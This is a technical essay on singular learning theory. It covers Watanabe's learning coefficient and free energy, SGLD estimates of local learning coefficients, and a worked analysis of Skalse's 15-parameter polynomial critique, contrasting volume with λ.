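Most losses are more complicated than bowls or simple products. Watanabe handles them with Heisuke Hironaka's 1964 theorem on the resolution of singularities, which guarantees a change of variables that turns the excess loss near each best point into a product of even powers, u₁^(2k₁)…u_d^(2k_d). The change of variables also rescales volumes by a factor that behaves like |u₁^(h₁)…u_d^(h_d)|. Then λ is the smallest of the ratios (h_j + 1)/(2k_j), and m is the largest number of variables that share this minimum at a single point.

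For the round bowl, setting w₁ = u₁ and w₂ = u₁u₂ turns w₁² + w₂² into u₁²(1 + u₂²). The bracket is never zero, so it doesn't affect the exponent. The factor u₁² gives k₁ = 1 and the stretching factor |u₁| gives h₁ = 1, so the ratio is (1 + 1)/2 = 1, as in the table.

Two rules cover the calculations that matter most for the debate.

- **Squared products.** The loss (w₁w₂…w_k)² is already a product of even powers, and each of its k variables has the ratio 1/2. At the origin, therefore, λ = 1/2 and m = k. Additional factors leave λ alone and raise the power of the logarithm. They also shrink c, which for uniform weights is 1/2 with two factors, 1/8 with three and 1/48 with four.
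- **Sums over separate weights.** If L = L_A + L_B and the two parts share no weights, their λ values add, and so do their values of m − 1. For example, w₁²w₂² + w₃²w₄² has λ = 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 and m − 1 = 1 + 1, so m = 3.

Lin (2010) proves the second rule in *Ideal-Theoretic Strategies for Asymptotic Approximation of Marginal Likelihood Integrals*. The function e^(−n(L_A + L_B)) is a product of two factors with no weights in common, so its integral over all the weights is the product of two separate integrals. Each behaves like n^(−λ)(ln n)^(m−1), so multiplying them adds the exponents.

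### Free energy and prediction error

The same kind of integral appears in Bayesian statistics. The evidence for a model is the probability it gives to the training data, averaged over the prior. The free energy F_n is minus the logarithm of the evidence, measured relative to the best weights w₀:

F_n = −ln ∫ e^(−n[L_n(w) − L_n(w₀)]) q(w) dw

Here L_n is the average loss on the n training examples, where the loss is minus the log probability that the network gives to the right answer. The exponential is close to 1 for weights whose excess loss is far below 1/n and close to 0 for weights far above it. The integral is therefore roughly V(1/n), and substituting the volume law gives Watanabe's expansion:

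F_n ≈ λ ln n − (m−1) ln ln n + O(1)

The O(1) term contains everything that stays bounded as n grows, including the volume constant, which enters as −ln c. For a one-weight model, changing the loss from w² to 100w² raises F_n by ln 10, or about 2.3, at every n. That is not negligible at n = 1,000, where λ ln n is about 3.5 for both losses. In a bowl with a thousand such weights, both numbers are a thousand times larger.

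A Bayesian predictor averages the predictions of all weight settings, weighted by their posterior probability. The evidence for n + 1 examples equals the evidence for n examples times the probability this predictor assigns to the next one. Its expected error on the next example, beyond that of the best weights, is therefore the expected increase in free energy, F_(n+1) − F_n. The leading term of the expansion, λ ln n, increases by λ ln(n + 1) − λ ln n, or about λ/n, and constants such as −ln c cancel.

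Watanabe's theorem gives an expected Bayes generalization error of about λ/n, whereas the classical formula gives d/(2n). With a million weights and 100,000 examples, the classical formula predicts an excess loss of 5 per example, which would make the network useless. If λ were 1,000, Watanabe's formula would predict an excess of 0.01.

The theorem requires the loss to be analytic, meaning that a power series describes it near every point. The model must also either be able to represent the truth exactly or satisfy a weaker condition on how much the loss varies between examples. Lau and colleagues say it is unclear whether real data meet the weaker condition.

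The result also applies only to the averaged predictor. A single best-fitting setting of the weights has an error of about C/n, where C is a different constant. In classical models C and λ both equal d/2, but in singular models C is generally larger than λ. Murfet and colleagues found that in small networks, even averaging over only the final layers gave lower error than using one trained setting. In a comment on Skalse's criticism, Patrick Foré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, defended λ/n as a "very satisfying answer" about Bayesian learning, but granted that few people train networks that way.

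### The explanation step by step

Put together, these results give the following explanation of why large networks generalize.

1. As n grows, the posterior concentrates on the regions of weight space with the lowest free energy. Among equally accurate regions, these are the most degenerate ones.
2. A degenerate region has few effective parameters, about 2λ, however many weights the network has.
3. The expected error of Bayesian prediction is about λ/n, so a model with few effective parameters predicts well.
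4. Gradient descent ends up in roughly the regions that the posterior favors, so trained networks predict well too.

The first premise follows from applying the free-energy expansion to each region separately. If two regions have the same loss and the same m, their posterior odds are n raised to the difference in λ, times a constant that depends partly on their values of c. If λ is 10 in one region and 12 in the other, the factor from λ alone favors the first region by a million to one at n = 1,000. If the regions have the same loss and the same λ, the one with the larger m is favored, as *Singular Geometry of Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) points out, but only by a power of ln n.

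The expansion also shows how long the posterior can favor a degenerate region over a more accurate one. Suppose the degenerate region's loss is higher by 0.01 but its λ is lower by 5. The extra loss adds 0.01n to its free energy and the lower λ subtracts 5 ln n, so, ignoring constants, the posterior favors the degenerate region until about 4,200 examples. Murfet warned in Filan's interview that the unknown lower-order terms could prevent such switches in practice, even in toy systems.

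The second premise is mostly a matter of definition, the third is Watanabe's theorem, and the fourth is unproven. Critics add that degenerate functions need not be simple, and that at realistic sample sizes n the volume constant can matter as much as λ.

### Estimating λ around a trained network

The λ in Watanabe's theorem describes the whole weight space, but training produces one setting, w*, which may not have the lowest loss in that space. Lau and colleagues therefore define a local learning coefficient, λ(w*), as the exponent of V(ε) when it is restricted to a small ball around w* in which no other setting has a lower loss. The global λ is the smallest local value among the settings with the lowest loss overall.

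The local coefficient doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates for the weights. Any smooth, invertible change of variables multiplies small volumes by a factor that stays between two positive constants, which can change V(ε) and c but not λ. For example, doubling the weights into a ReLU neuron and halving the weights out of it can change the curvature of the loss without changing λ.

Nobody can compute λ(w*) exactly for a realistic network, so Lau and colleagues estimate it by sampling.

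1. Start at the trained weights w*.
2. Repeatedly take a small gradient step on a batch of training data, pull the weights slightly back towards w*, and add random noise. This procedure is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). It approximately samples weights with probability proportional to exp(−nβL_n(w) − (γ/2)|w − w*|²), where γ sets the strength of the pull.
3. Average the training loss over the sampled weights, subtract the loss at w*, and multiply by nβ.

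The distribution in step 2 is a tempered posterior. Setting β below 1 weakens the influence of the data, so the weights spread further. Lau and colleagues set β = 1/ln n, following *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (2012). Watanabe proved there that the average loss at this setting matches the free energy up to and including the λ ln n term.

The procedure works because the average excess loss in a tempered posterior is about λ/(nβ). For L = w², the samples follow a Gaussian with variance 1/(2nβ), so the average of w² is 1/(2nβ), and multiplying by nβ gives 1/2. For L = w⁴, the average loss multiplied by nβ is 1/4. With 50,000 training examples, nβ is about 4,600, so an average rise in loss of 0.02 would give an estimate of about 92 for λ.

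Several steps in this chain are approximate. The pull towards w* replaces the hard boundary of the ball, and Lau and colleagues only conjecture that this leaves λ unchanged for suitable γ. *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025) reports that researchers often use other values of β because the sampler behaves better with them. The estimate can be negative if w* is not a minimum.

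The best way to check estimates of λ is to use a model whose λ is already known. Lau and colleagues used deep linear networks, which have many layers but no nonlinear function between them, and for which Miki Aoyagi had derived exact values. The estimates closely matched these values in networks with up to 100 million weights. Exact values are known for few models, however. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) gives an algorithm that always finds the exact local value, but only for polynomials in two variables. Without known values, it is hard to tune SGLD or tell whether it has converged.

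For a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, Lau and colleagues could only compare estimates of the learning coefficient with one another. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all gave lower estimates and higher test accuracy, even though most of the networks had reached nearly zero training loss. The degeneracy explanation predicts this pattern, but it is a correlation, and the training settings could affect accuracy in other ways.

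Researchers have since extended the estimator to reinforcement learning, in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026), and to networks that solve differential equations, in *Statistical Learning Analysis of Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026). Researchers have also applied it, along with related methods, to language models with up to 6.9 billion weights and to a reward model with 9 billion.

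*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) reports the most recent measurements. They studied how Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion weights, closes nested brackets. They estimated the learning coefficient for each of its 144 components (attention heads and feedforward blocks) at 154 points during training. At the end of training, components with higher estimates tended to be those whose removal changed the model's predictions most, with a rank correlation of 0.64. On brackets in natural text, the correlation was 0.16.

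Ji and colleagues also found a problem with the usual sampler. At standard settings, SGLD moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions, so the samples were no longer near w* in any useful sense. A pull strong enough to prevent this left the data with almost no influence on the samples. They therefore restricted the samples to a region where the predictions stayed nearly the same. Inside it, the loss was almost exactly quadratic. For a quadratic loss with curvatures μ_i (here the second derivatives of the loss), the estimate has a simple formula:

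λ̂ = ½ Σ nβμ_i / (nβμ_i + γ)

A direction contributes nearly 1/2 if nβμ_i is much larger than γ and almost nothing if it is much smaller. If some directions were steep and the rest completely flat, the sum would approach half the number of steep directions as nβ grew. The curvatures in Pythia-1B had no clear gap between steep and flat directions. When Ji and colleagues raised nβ/γ from 10⁴ to 10⁶, the quadratic estimate grew roughly fifteenfold without leveling off. The corrections from higher powers of the weights, which they could check at 10⁴, were typically about 0.03% of the estimate. At these scales, the estimate is a count of the directions steeper than a threshold the experimenter chooses, and it had not converged to the exponent in Watanabe's theorem.

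## Skalse's polynomial example

Singular learning theory predicts that a Bayesian learner will favor degenerate solutions, but a degenerate solution does not necessarily compute a simple function. Joar Skalse criticized the theory on these grounds in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, a November 2023 post on the AI Alignment Forum to which Murfet, Hoogland and Foré replied. The post's main example is a polynomial with 15 parameters. Skalse's claim about its learning coefficients is wrong, but a slightly modified polynomial supports Skalse's conclusion.

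### The argument

Skalse starts by narrowing the question. Classical learning theory already guarantees that, with unlimited data, a learner with a suitably limited set of functions will get close to the best of them. What needs explaining is good generalization from few examples. Skalse contrasts a network with 500,000 parameters, which generalizes well from 50,000 images of digits, with a polynomial of degree 500,000 fitted to 50,000 points, which one would expect to generalize badly. (The contrast is less sharp than it looks. A commenter pointed out that polynomial regression can also show double descent.)

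The argument then has three premises and a conclusion.

1. To explain how a learner generalizes, we have to understand its inductive bias.
2. The inductive bias of a Bayesian learner with parameters depends on its prior over the parameters and on its parameter-function map.
3. SLT abstracts away from both.
4. SLT therefore cannot explain generalization.

Proponents of SLT can try to avoid this problem by assuming that regions with low λ compute simple functions. Skalse objects that the theory doesn't guarantee this, since one can build some learners in which low λ corresponds to complex functions and others in which it corresponds to simple ones. Skalse's criticism was aimed partly at an essay by Hoogland that connected complex singularities, fewer parameters, simpler functions and better generalization with double-headed arrows. Murfet defended the expression in its context, but agreed that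 such essays could mislead readers into thinking SLT had explained why neural networks in particular generalize.

Foré disputed the third premise, arguing that λ depends on the true distribution, the prior and the parameter-function map. Foré is right about the map, since a weight that enters the model as w gives a different λ from one that enters as w². The prior matters much less, because any smooth prior that is positive at the best parameters gives the same λ. A more accurate premise is that λ describes how the map behaves near the parameters that compute the true function, and contains no information about whether that function is simple.

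Skalse also calls Watanabe's theorem on prediction error "a kind of Bayesian sleight of hand", because it guarantees good predictions only relative to the learner's own prior. That guarantee is of little use unless the prior resembles the problems people actually face. One commenter accepted this reading but still thought the result was substantial. As an analogy, the commenter wrote that it is worth knowing that a photon follows a locally fastest path, even if that path is not the simplest one.

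Skalse's description is a little too strong. The formula λ/n holds for each fixed truth the model can represent, not just on average over truths drawn from the prior. But it holds only for large n, and the prior affects how large n has to be. The expected excess error summed over the first n examples is the free energy, roughly −ln V(1/n). A learner that gives the truth little volume therefore makes more errors early on, which is the period Skalse is asking about.

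### Skalse's alternative

Skalse's own explanation combines two claims. The first is that P(f) is very roughly 2^(−K(f)), the exponential bias towards simple functions that Valle Pérez and colleagues argued for in 2018. The second is that training with SGD is, to a first approximation, like drawing at random from all the parameters that fit the training data and are not too far from the origin. Skalse relies for the second claim on the experiments in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2021).

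One could repair the SLT explanation by assuming that the map favors simple functions and that low λ usually goes with simplicity. Skalse thinks both assumptions are probably true of neural networks. But the first assumption and the claim about SGD together already explain generalization, so the explanation would not need λ.

This alternative also works only if most real problems have simple answers. Skalse acknowledged in the comments that this is an assumption about the world, which mathematics cannot prove. Another commenter argued that Skalse had not explained the simplicity bias either, because the coding-theorem bound applies to polynomial fits as much as to neural networks. The lookup table example showed the same weakness.

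### Fifteen parameters and five coefficients

The example is a learner that fits polynomials of degree four:

f(x) = θ₁x⁴ + θ₂θ₃x³ + θ₄θ₅θ₆x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀x + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅

The coefficient of x⁴ is a single parameter, the coefficient of x³ is a product of two, and so on up to five for the constant term. Skalse supposes that the learner has seen one example, with input 1 and output 1. The functions 1, x, x², x³ and x⁴ all fit it, but at x = 2 they predict 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. Skalse considers the constant function the best guess because it is the simplest. According to Skalse, x⁴ has the lowest λ, because the parameters can move in more directions around it without changing the function. The learner would then prefer x⁴ to the simpler constant function.

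Some early comments quote a version with the order reversed, where the constant term was a single parameter and the coefficient of x⁴ was the product of five parameters. The training example was also different, with input 0 and output 0. Murfet noticed that many parameter settings compute the zero function too, and was not sure which function had the lower λ. Another commenter objected that in this version the constant solution had 14 degrees of freedom and "by far" the lowest λ. Skalse agreed that the parameters were "the wrong way around" and swapped them.

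Both Skalse and this commenter were counting flat directions. In the corrected version, the most degenerate setting for x⁴ has θ₁ = 1 and every other parameter at zero. Any one of the other 14 parameters can then change on its own without affecting the function. The constant function has 13 flat directions at its most degenerate settings. Nine parameters can each change alone, and four more directions keep the product of the last five parameters equal to 1. So x⁴ does have more flat directions, but its 14 parameters are not free to change together. If θ₂ and θ₃ both move away from zero, for example, an x³ term appears, so counting flat directions at one point does not give λ.

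### Every target has the same λ

We can calculate λ for each target with the rules for products and sums. Suppose the true function is one of the five, the noise is Gaussian, and the inputs take at least five different values. The excess loss then lies between two constant multiples of the sum of the squared errors in the five coefficients, so it has the same λ and m as that sum. The coefficients share no parameters, so their contributions to λ add up, as do those to m − 1.

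- A coefficient whose true value is 0 and which has k factors contributes a squared product, such as (θ₄θ₅θ₆)². This has λ = 1/2 and m = k.
- A coefficient whose true value is 1 contributes a term such as (θ₄θ₅θ₆ − 1)². The settings with θ₄θ₅θ₆ = 1 form a smooth surface, and the loss rises quadratically on either side of it, so λ = 1/2 and m = 1.

Each of the five coefficients contributes 1/2 to λ whether its true value is 0 or 1, so λ = 5/2 for every target and only m differs. If the true function is x⁴, the four zero coefficients have 2, 3, 4 and 5 factors, so m − 1 = 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10 and m = 11. If the true function is the constant 1, the zero coefficients have 1, 2, 3 and 4 factors, so m − 1 = 0 + 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 and m = 7.

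An ordinary polynomial with five free coefficients also has λ = 5/2. Watanabe's formula gives both learners an expected Bayesian error of about 2.5/n on large samples, so the ten extra parameters do not worsen generalization at that scale. Skalse expected the 15-parameter learner to generalize worse than a simple learner without redundant parameters. It can do so on small samples, but λ does not predict this.

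These values describe a learner with enough data to tell the five functions apart. With Skalse's single example, the loss is proportional to (f(1) − 1)², where

f(1) = θ₁ + θ₂θ₃ + θ₄θ₅θ₆ + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀ + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅

Because θ₁ appears on its own, we can pick any values for the other 14 parameters and solve for the θ₁ that fits the example. The perfect fits form a 14-dimensional surface with no singular points. If we use u = f(1) − 1 as a coordinate in place of θ₁, the loss is u², so λ = 1/2 and m = 1 at every perfect fit. All five candidate functions lie on this surface, so neither λ nor m distinguishes them.

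### The volumes are different

The learner does favor x⁴, because x⁴ has more volume. Suppose each parameter is uniformly distributed between −2 and 2, and a random draw matches a function if all five of the draw's coefficients are within 0.1 of the function's. The volume of each function is then a product of five probabilities.

For a coefficient with k factors, let t = 0.1/2^k and L = ln(1/t). The chance that the coefficient is within 0.1 of zero is

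t × (1 + L + L²/2! + … + L^(k−1)/(k−1)!)

The chance that it is within 0.1 of 1 is very nearly

0.1 × (k ln 2)^(k−1) / (2^k (k−1)!)

Both formulas hold because −ln(|θ|/2) has an exponential distribution when θ is uniform between −2 and 2. For the constant term, which has five factors, t is 0.003125 and L is 5.77. The sum in brackets is 1 + 5.77 + 16.64 + 31.99 + 46.13, or about 101.5, and multiplying it by t gives 0.317. The second formula gives 0.0188.

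| Coefficient of | Factors | Within 0.1 of 0 | Within 0.1 of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x⁴ | 1 | 5.00% | 5.00% |
| x³ | 2 | 11.72% | 3.47% |
| x² | 3 | 18.73% | 2.71% |
| x | 4 | 25.46% | 2.23% |
| 1 (constant term) | 5 | 31.73% | 1.89% |

A product is small whenever any one of its factors is small, so coefficients with more factors are more likely to be near zero. To match x⁴, a draw needs θ₁ near 1 and the other four coefficients near zero:

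0.0500 × 0.1172 × 0.1873 × 0.2546 × 0.3173 ≈ 8.9 × 10⁻⁵

To match the constant function 1, it needs the first four coefficients near zero and the last near 1:

0.0500 × 0.1172 × 0.1873 × 0.2546 × 0.0189 ≈ 5.3 × 10⁻⁶

The first volume is about 17 times the second. The whole difference comes from the constant term, because θ₁ is as likely to be near 1 as near 0 and the other three probabilities are the same in both products.

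| Function | λ | m | Volume | Volume relative to f(x) = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x⁴ | 5/2 | 11 | 8.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 17 |
| x³ | 5/2 | 10 | 2.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.0 |
| x² | 5/2 | 9 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.4 |
| x | 5/2 | 8 | 7.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.5 |
| 1 | 5/2 | 7 | 5.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 |

All five functions fit Skalse's example perfectly, so seeing it barely changes these ratios. The bias Skalse described is therefore real, but it comes from volume, which is the quantity in Skalse's own explanation. In the reversed version, the same calculation gives the constant function 17 times the volume of x⁴, so that learner favors simplicity. The learning coefficient λ is 5/2 for every target in both versions. This is arguably better evidence for Skalse's conclusion than the original claim, because the two learners have opposite biases but the same λ.

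The size of the bias depends on the tolerance and the prior. Tightening the tolerance from 0.1 to 0.01 and then to 0.001 raises the ratio between x⁴ and 1 from 17 to 51 and then to 122. A difference of 1/2 in λ would have multiplied the ratio by about ten at each step. It grows more slowly here because the growth comes from m, which adds powers of a logarithm. At a tolerance of 0.1, the asymptotic volume law, which keeps only the highest power of the logarithm, gives a ratio of 0.2 and so wrongly favors 1. Widening the range of the parameters to between −4 and 4 reduces the true ratio at that tolerance from 17 to about 5, without changing λ or m.

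Skalse's further claim that the same thing would happen with 500,000 parameters and 50,000 data points is wrong if the larger polynomial follows the same pattern. Since 1 + 2 + … + 999 = 499,500, that polynomial would have only about 999 coefficients, and 50,000 exact points would determine all of them. For the claim to hold, the polynomial would need many more coefficients with fewer factors each.

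### A polynomial in which λ does favor complexity

Replacing the products with powers gives a polynomial that does what Skalse wanted:

f(x) = θ₁x⁴ + θ₂²x³ + θ₃³x² + θ₄⁴x + θ₅⁵

If a coefficient θ^k has a true value of zero, its squared error is θ^(2k), which has λ = 1/(2k). If its true value is 1, the loss is quadratic near θ = 1, and λ is 1/2 as before. When the truth is x⁴, the total is

λ = 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/6 + 1/8 + 1/10 ≈ 1.14

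When the target function is the constant 1, the last term is 1/2 instead of 1/10, and λ is about 1.54. The values for x³, x² and x lie in between, at 1.39, 1.48 and 1.52, so λ falls as the degree of the target rises. By Watanabe's formula, this learner would need about 35% more data to learn the constant function than to learn x⁴ to the same accuracy.

Here too, x⁴ has more volume than the constant function, about 31 times as much with the same range and a tolerance of 0.1. The ratio grows about sixfold each time the tolerance becomes ten times stricter. This confirms Skalse's general point that a function with low λ need not be simple. However, θ₁ still appears on its own, so λ is 1/2 at every perfect fit to the single training example and does not determine which function the learner favors after that example.

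### The cost of refining an answer

Murfet did not dispute that such models exist, but replied that Skalse had compared two different kinds of complexity. Kolmogorov complexity is the number of bits needed to specify a function from scratch, whereas λ measures how many extra bits are needed to refine a parameter that is already nearly right. A learner can need fewer extra bits to refine an approximate x² than an approximate zero function, even if people regard zero as simpler.

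Murfet also warned against reading the free-energy formula as a preference for solutions that dominate large regions of parameter space. The overall size of a region affects only the constant term in the formula, while λ depends on structure at a much finer scale.

We can check this distinction on the 15-parameter polynomial. Tightening the tolerance on each coefficient from 0.1 to 0.01 shrinks the volume around x⁴ by a factor of about 4,400, or 12.1 bits. For the constant function, the factor is about 13,300, or 13.7 bits. From λ alone, we would predict a factor of 100,000, or 16.6 bits, for both. The volume around x⁴ therefore shrinks by 1.6 bits less than the volume around the constant function, a difference that λ doesn't capture. At a tolerance of 0.1, the two volumes already differ by more than that, about 4.1 bits. Most of the learner's preference at this tolerance therefore comes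 from the size of the regions, which is the part of the free energy that Murfet set aside.

Skalse accepted Murfet's distinction and took it as support for the criticism. If λ measures something other than the complexity that matters for prediction, a low λ does not by itself explain why a network generalizes from few examples. Another commenter replied that SLT would be the better theory of networks if the functions they learn are simple in the sense of λ. Skalse answered that a function's λ depends on the architecture that represents it. Skalse added that the polynomial satisfies SLT's assumptions and would still generalize badly, so those assumptions are not enough to explain good generalization.

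### Symmetries and crossing planes

Hoogland thought the example was pathological because its symmetries are the same everywhere in parameter space. Doubling θ₂ and halving θ₃ leaves the function unchanged at any setting, and similar rescalings work for the other products. Networks also have local degeneracies, which exist only at some settings, and Hoogland expects simpler functions to have more of them. On this view, λ should be compared with the highest value in the same model class, because only relative differences affect what is learned, and in the 15-parameter polynomial these differences are all zero.

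Hoogland is right about the rescalings, but the polynomial's degeneracy is not the same everywhere. The solutions of θ₂θ₃ = 1 form a smooth hyperbola, while those of θ₂θ₃ = 0 form two lines that cross at the origin. With five factors, the product is zero on five crossing hyperplanes, each with one parameter equal to zero and the other four free. These crossings are local features in Hoogland's sense. They exist only when the coefficient is zero, and they are why m is 11 for x⁴ and 7 for the constant function.

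In this polynomial, the crossings raise m without lowering λ. *Learning zero, and what SLT gets wrong about it* makes a similar claim about a network with 128 tanh neurons and no biases that has to output zero. The network does this if all its outgoing weights are zero or all its incoming weights are zero. The essay gives λ as 64, half the number of outgoing weights, and states that the extra degeneracy where such sets of weights meet is too weak to reduce it.

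That value is too high, as a calculation with two neurons shows. Let the incoming weights be b₁ and b₂ and the outgoing weights a₁ and a₂. When b₁ and b₂ are small, the output is approximately

(a₁b₁ + a₂b₂)x − (a₁b₁³ + a₂b₂³)x³/3

Suppose the output must stay within about δ of zero, so the loss is about δ². If b₁ and b₂ have ordinary, distinct values, a₁ and a₂ must both be of order δ. These settings have a volume of about δ², which corresponds to λ = 1, half the number of outgoing weights. But if b₁ and b₂ are both about δ^(1/3), the cubic term is automatically about δ, and only a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ still has to be below δ. A fraction of about δ^(2/3) of the possible outgoing weights meet this condition, and a fraction of about δ^(2/3) of the possible incoming weights are this small. The region therefore has a volume of about δ^(4/3), far more than δ² when δ is small, so λ is at most 2/3. If we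 divide the 128 neurons into 64 pairs and require each pair to output nearly zero, λ is at most 64 × 2/3, or about 43.

So degeneracies that meet can lower λ in a network, although they don't in Skalse's polynomial. The polynomial's coefficients share no parameters, so each one contributes its own 1/2. In the network, every neuron affects both the x term and the x³ term, and making the incoming weights small nearly satisfies the second condition without any further constraint. This supports Hoogland's view that the polynomial is a poor model of a neural network, though not for the reason Hoogland gave. Skalse also called the example "definitely pathological" and expected λ to correlate with simplicity in real networks. But Skalse maintained that this correlation has to come from facts about the networks' parameter-function maps, which Watanabe's general theorems do not provide.

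## What volume and its scaling rate each determine at finite data

In Skalse's polynomial, λ is the same for all five targets, yet x⁴ has 17 times the volume of the constant function. This is possible because λ is the slope of a curve and volume is its height. If we take the logarithm of the volume law and ignore the multiplicity, we get

ln V(ε) ≈ ln c + λ ln ε

Plotted against ln ε, the log of the volume is a straight line with slope λ and intercept ln c. Two regions of weight space can have the same λ but very different values of c.

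The line is straight only for small ε. At larger tolerances its slope, d ln V / d ln ε, can differ from λ, which is the slope's limit as ε goes to zero. λ alone is therefore not enough to recover the free energy, but one can recover it by measuring the slope at many tolerances and integrating, as a footnote to *Learning zero, and what SLT gets wrong about it* explains.

### Slope and height

Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, measure the "local volume" V, which is the share of the initialization distribution that lies in a neighborhood of a trained network where some cost stays below a cutoff. They distinguish this from the local learning coefficient because they want V itself instead of its slope, want it over the full range of cutoffs, and want to compare it between largely unrelated neighborhoods, such as those of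 networks that generalize well and badly. Their preferred cost is the KL divergence, which measures how much a network's predicted probabilities differ from the trained network's. It is zero at the trained network by definition, so that network need not be at a minimum of the loss.

Some proponents of SLT have nevertheless described the local learning coefficient as a way to measure the volume of a basin, the low-loss region around a minimum. The coefficient measures how fast that volume shrinks, not how large it is. One defense is that dimension eventually determines which region has more volume. If both are thin enough, a layer around a surface has more volume than a tube around a curve, however small the surface and however long the curve. But how thin they must be depends on those sizes, which λ leaves out. In the free energy, λ ln n − ln c, the importance of the constant relative to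 the first term falls only as 1/ln n, so going from a thousand examples to a million only halves it.

### A crossover at 22,000 examples

Suppose two regions contain equally good solutions. The first has λ = 10 and the second has λ = 12, but the second has a volume constant e²⁰ times larger, a factor of about 485 million. After n examples, the posterior lies mostly on weights whose excess loss is below about 1/n. The odds in favor of the second region are therefore roughly

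V₂(1/n) / V₁(1/n) = e²⁰ / n²

The odds are even at n = e¹⁰, or about 22,000. With less data, the less degenerate region has more of the posterior.

This estimate treats 1/n as a sharp cutoff, but the posterior weights each setting by e^(−nL), where L is its excess loss. Integrating that weight gives each region a mass of c Γ(λ+1) n^(−λ), where Γ(λ+1) equals λ! when λ is a whole number. The Γ factors multiply the odds by 12!/10! = 132 and move the crossover to about 253,000 examples.

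| Examples | Odds for the second region, sharp cutoff | Odds for the second region, full integral |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 485 | 64,000 |
| 10,000 | 4.9 | 640 |
| 100,000 | 0.049 | 6.4 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00049 | 0.064 |

With the sharp cutoff, the crossover is at n = exp(Δ ln c / Δλ), where Δ ln c and Δλ are the gaps between the two regions. With Δλ = 2, raising the gap in ln c from 20 to 100 moves the crossover to e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹ examples. Small differences in width can produce a gap of nearly this size. If one region is 10% wider than another in each of 1,000 directions, the gap in ln c is about 95.

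The crossover also affects the error rate. Watanabe's formula uses the smaller of the two λ values, 10, but while the second region has most of the posterior, the expected error on the next example is closer to 12/n than to 10/n.

### Total error and current error

An identity connects the two accounts. A Bayesian learner's expected excess error on the next example equals the expected rise in free energy when that example is added. Summing these rises over the first n examples gives

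G₀ + G₁ + … + G₍ₙ₋₁₎ = E[F_n] ≈ −ln V(1/n) ≈ λ ln n − ln c

Here G_k is the expected excess error on the next example after the learner has seen k examples. The first equality is exact. Errors of λ/k would add up to the λ ln n on the right, so −ln c is roughly the extra error the learner makes before its errors settle to λ/k. The volume determines the total error over the course of learning, and λ determines how fast the error falls later.

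If λ = 100, ln c = −10,000 and n = 100,000, the total is 10,000 + 1,151 = 11,151 nats (a nat is the unit of log loss with natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits). The constant c accounts for 90% of this total. The average is 0.11 nats per example, but the expected error on the next example is 100/100,000 = 0.001.

If the labels are binary and the learner never does worse than a coin toss, it loses at most ln 2, or 0.69 nats, on each example. Losing 10,000 nats therefore takes at least 14,400 examples. At n = 10,000, λ/n would predict an error of 0.01, but the learner can't yet have reached the phase where λ/n applies.

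A second learner has λ = 200 and ln c = −1,000. After 100,000 examples, its expected error on the next example is 0.002, twice that of the learner with the lower λ, but its total error is only about 3,300 nats. With just 10,000 examples, the second learner could already be in its λ/n phase, while the first could not.

The Oxford group's bound on test error, roughly ln(1/p)/n, fits into the same identity. If a learner discards every weight setting that misses a training example, the evidence is p, the share of weight space that remains. The bound is then F_n/n, the learner's average error so far. A learner's current error is usually below its past average, which is one reason these bounds exceed measured errors.

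Bushnaq (2025), in *From SLT to AIT*, proves a related bound that needs no limit and doesn't assume that all the examples come from the same source. The bound holds for any reference weights w* and tolerance ε. The neighborhood of w* consists of all weights whose log probabilities are within ε of those of w* for every possible input and label. The neighborhood's share of the prior is v.

1. The learner's probability for the observed labels is an average, over the prior, of the probability that each weight setting gives them.
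2. Dropping every setting outside the neighborhood can only lower this probability.
3. Inside the neighborhood, each prediction is at least e^(−ε) times that of w*. Over n examples, the product is at least e^(−nε) times that of w*.
4. The learner's probability for all the labels is therefore at least v e^(−nε) times that of w*. Taking minus logarithms gives

total error ≤ −ln v + nε + total error of w*

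A larger tolerance increases v but also increases nε. If v follows the law cε^λ, the best tolerance is ε = λ/n, which shrinks as n grows. With the same numbers as before (λ = 100, ln c = −10,000 and n = 100,000), the first two terms total 10,791 nats. The full posterior integral, including the Γ factor, gives 10,788, so the bound is only slightly looser.

The bound still holds if the test data differ from the training data, because it doesn't require the examples to come from the same distribution. The drawback is that v requires agreement on every possible input, whereas V(ε) requires only a low average loss on the training distribution.

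Scherlis and Belrose reach a similar sum through minimum description length, the principle that a good model should compress its data. Specifying a network to within its neighborhood takes about −log₂ V bits, and correcting its predictions on the data takes additional bits. Two networks that fit equally well can need very different numbers of bits to specify, and a network that needs fewer bits in total is more likely to generalize.

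### Networks with thresholded outputs

In the Oxford group's experiments on seven-bit inputs, the exponent is zero and only the volume constant varies between target functions. Suppose the loss is the fraction of the 128 inputs that a network classifies wrongly. It is zero for weights that compute the target function f and at least 1/128 for all other weights, so V(ε) equals the volume constant, P(f), for every tolerance ε below 1/128.

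This requires f to occupy a region of positive volume, which functions in these networks typically do. A network's raw output changes continuously with its weights. If none of the 128 outputs is exactly at the threshold, a small enough change in the weights leaves all 128 answers the same, so all the weights in a small ball around the original ones compute f. An exception requires an output exactly at the threshold. For example, a model that outputs 1 only if −w² ≥ 0 does so only at w = 0, a single point with no volume.

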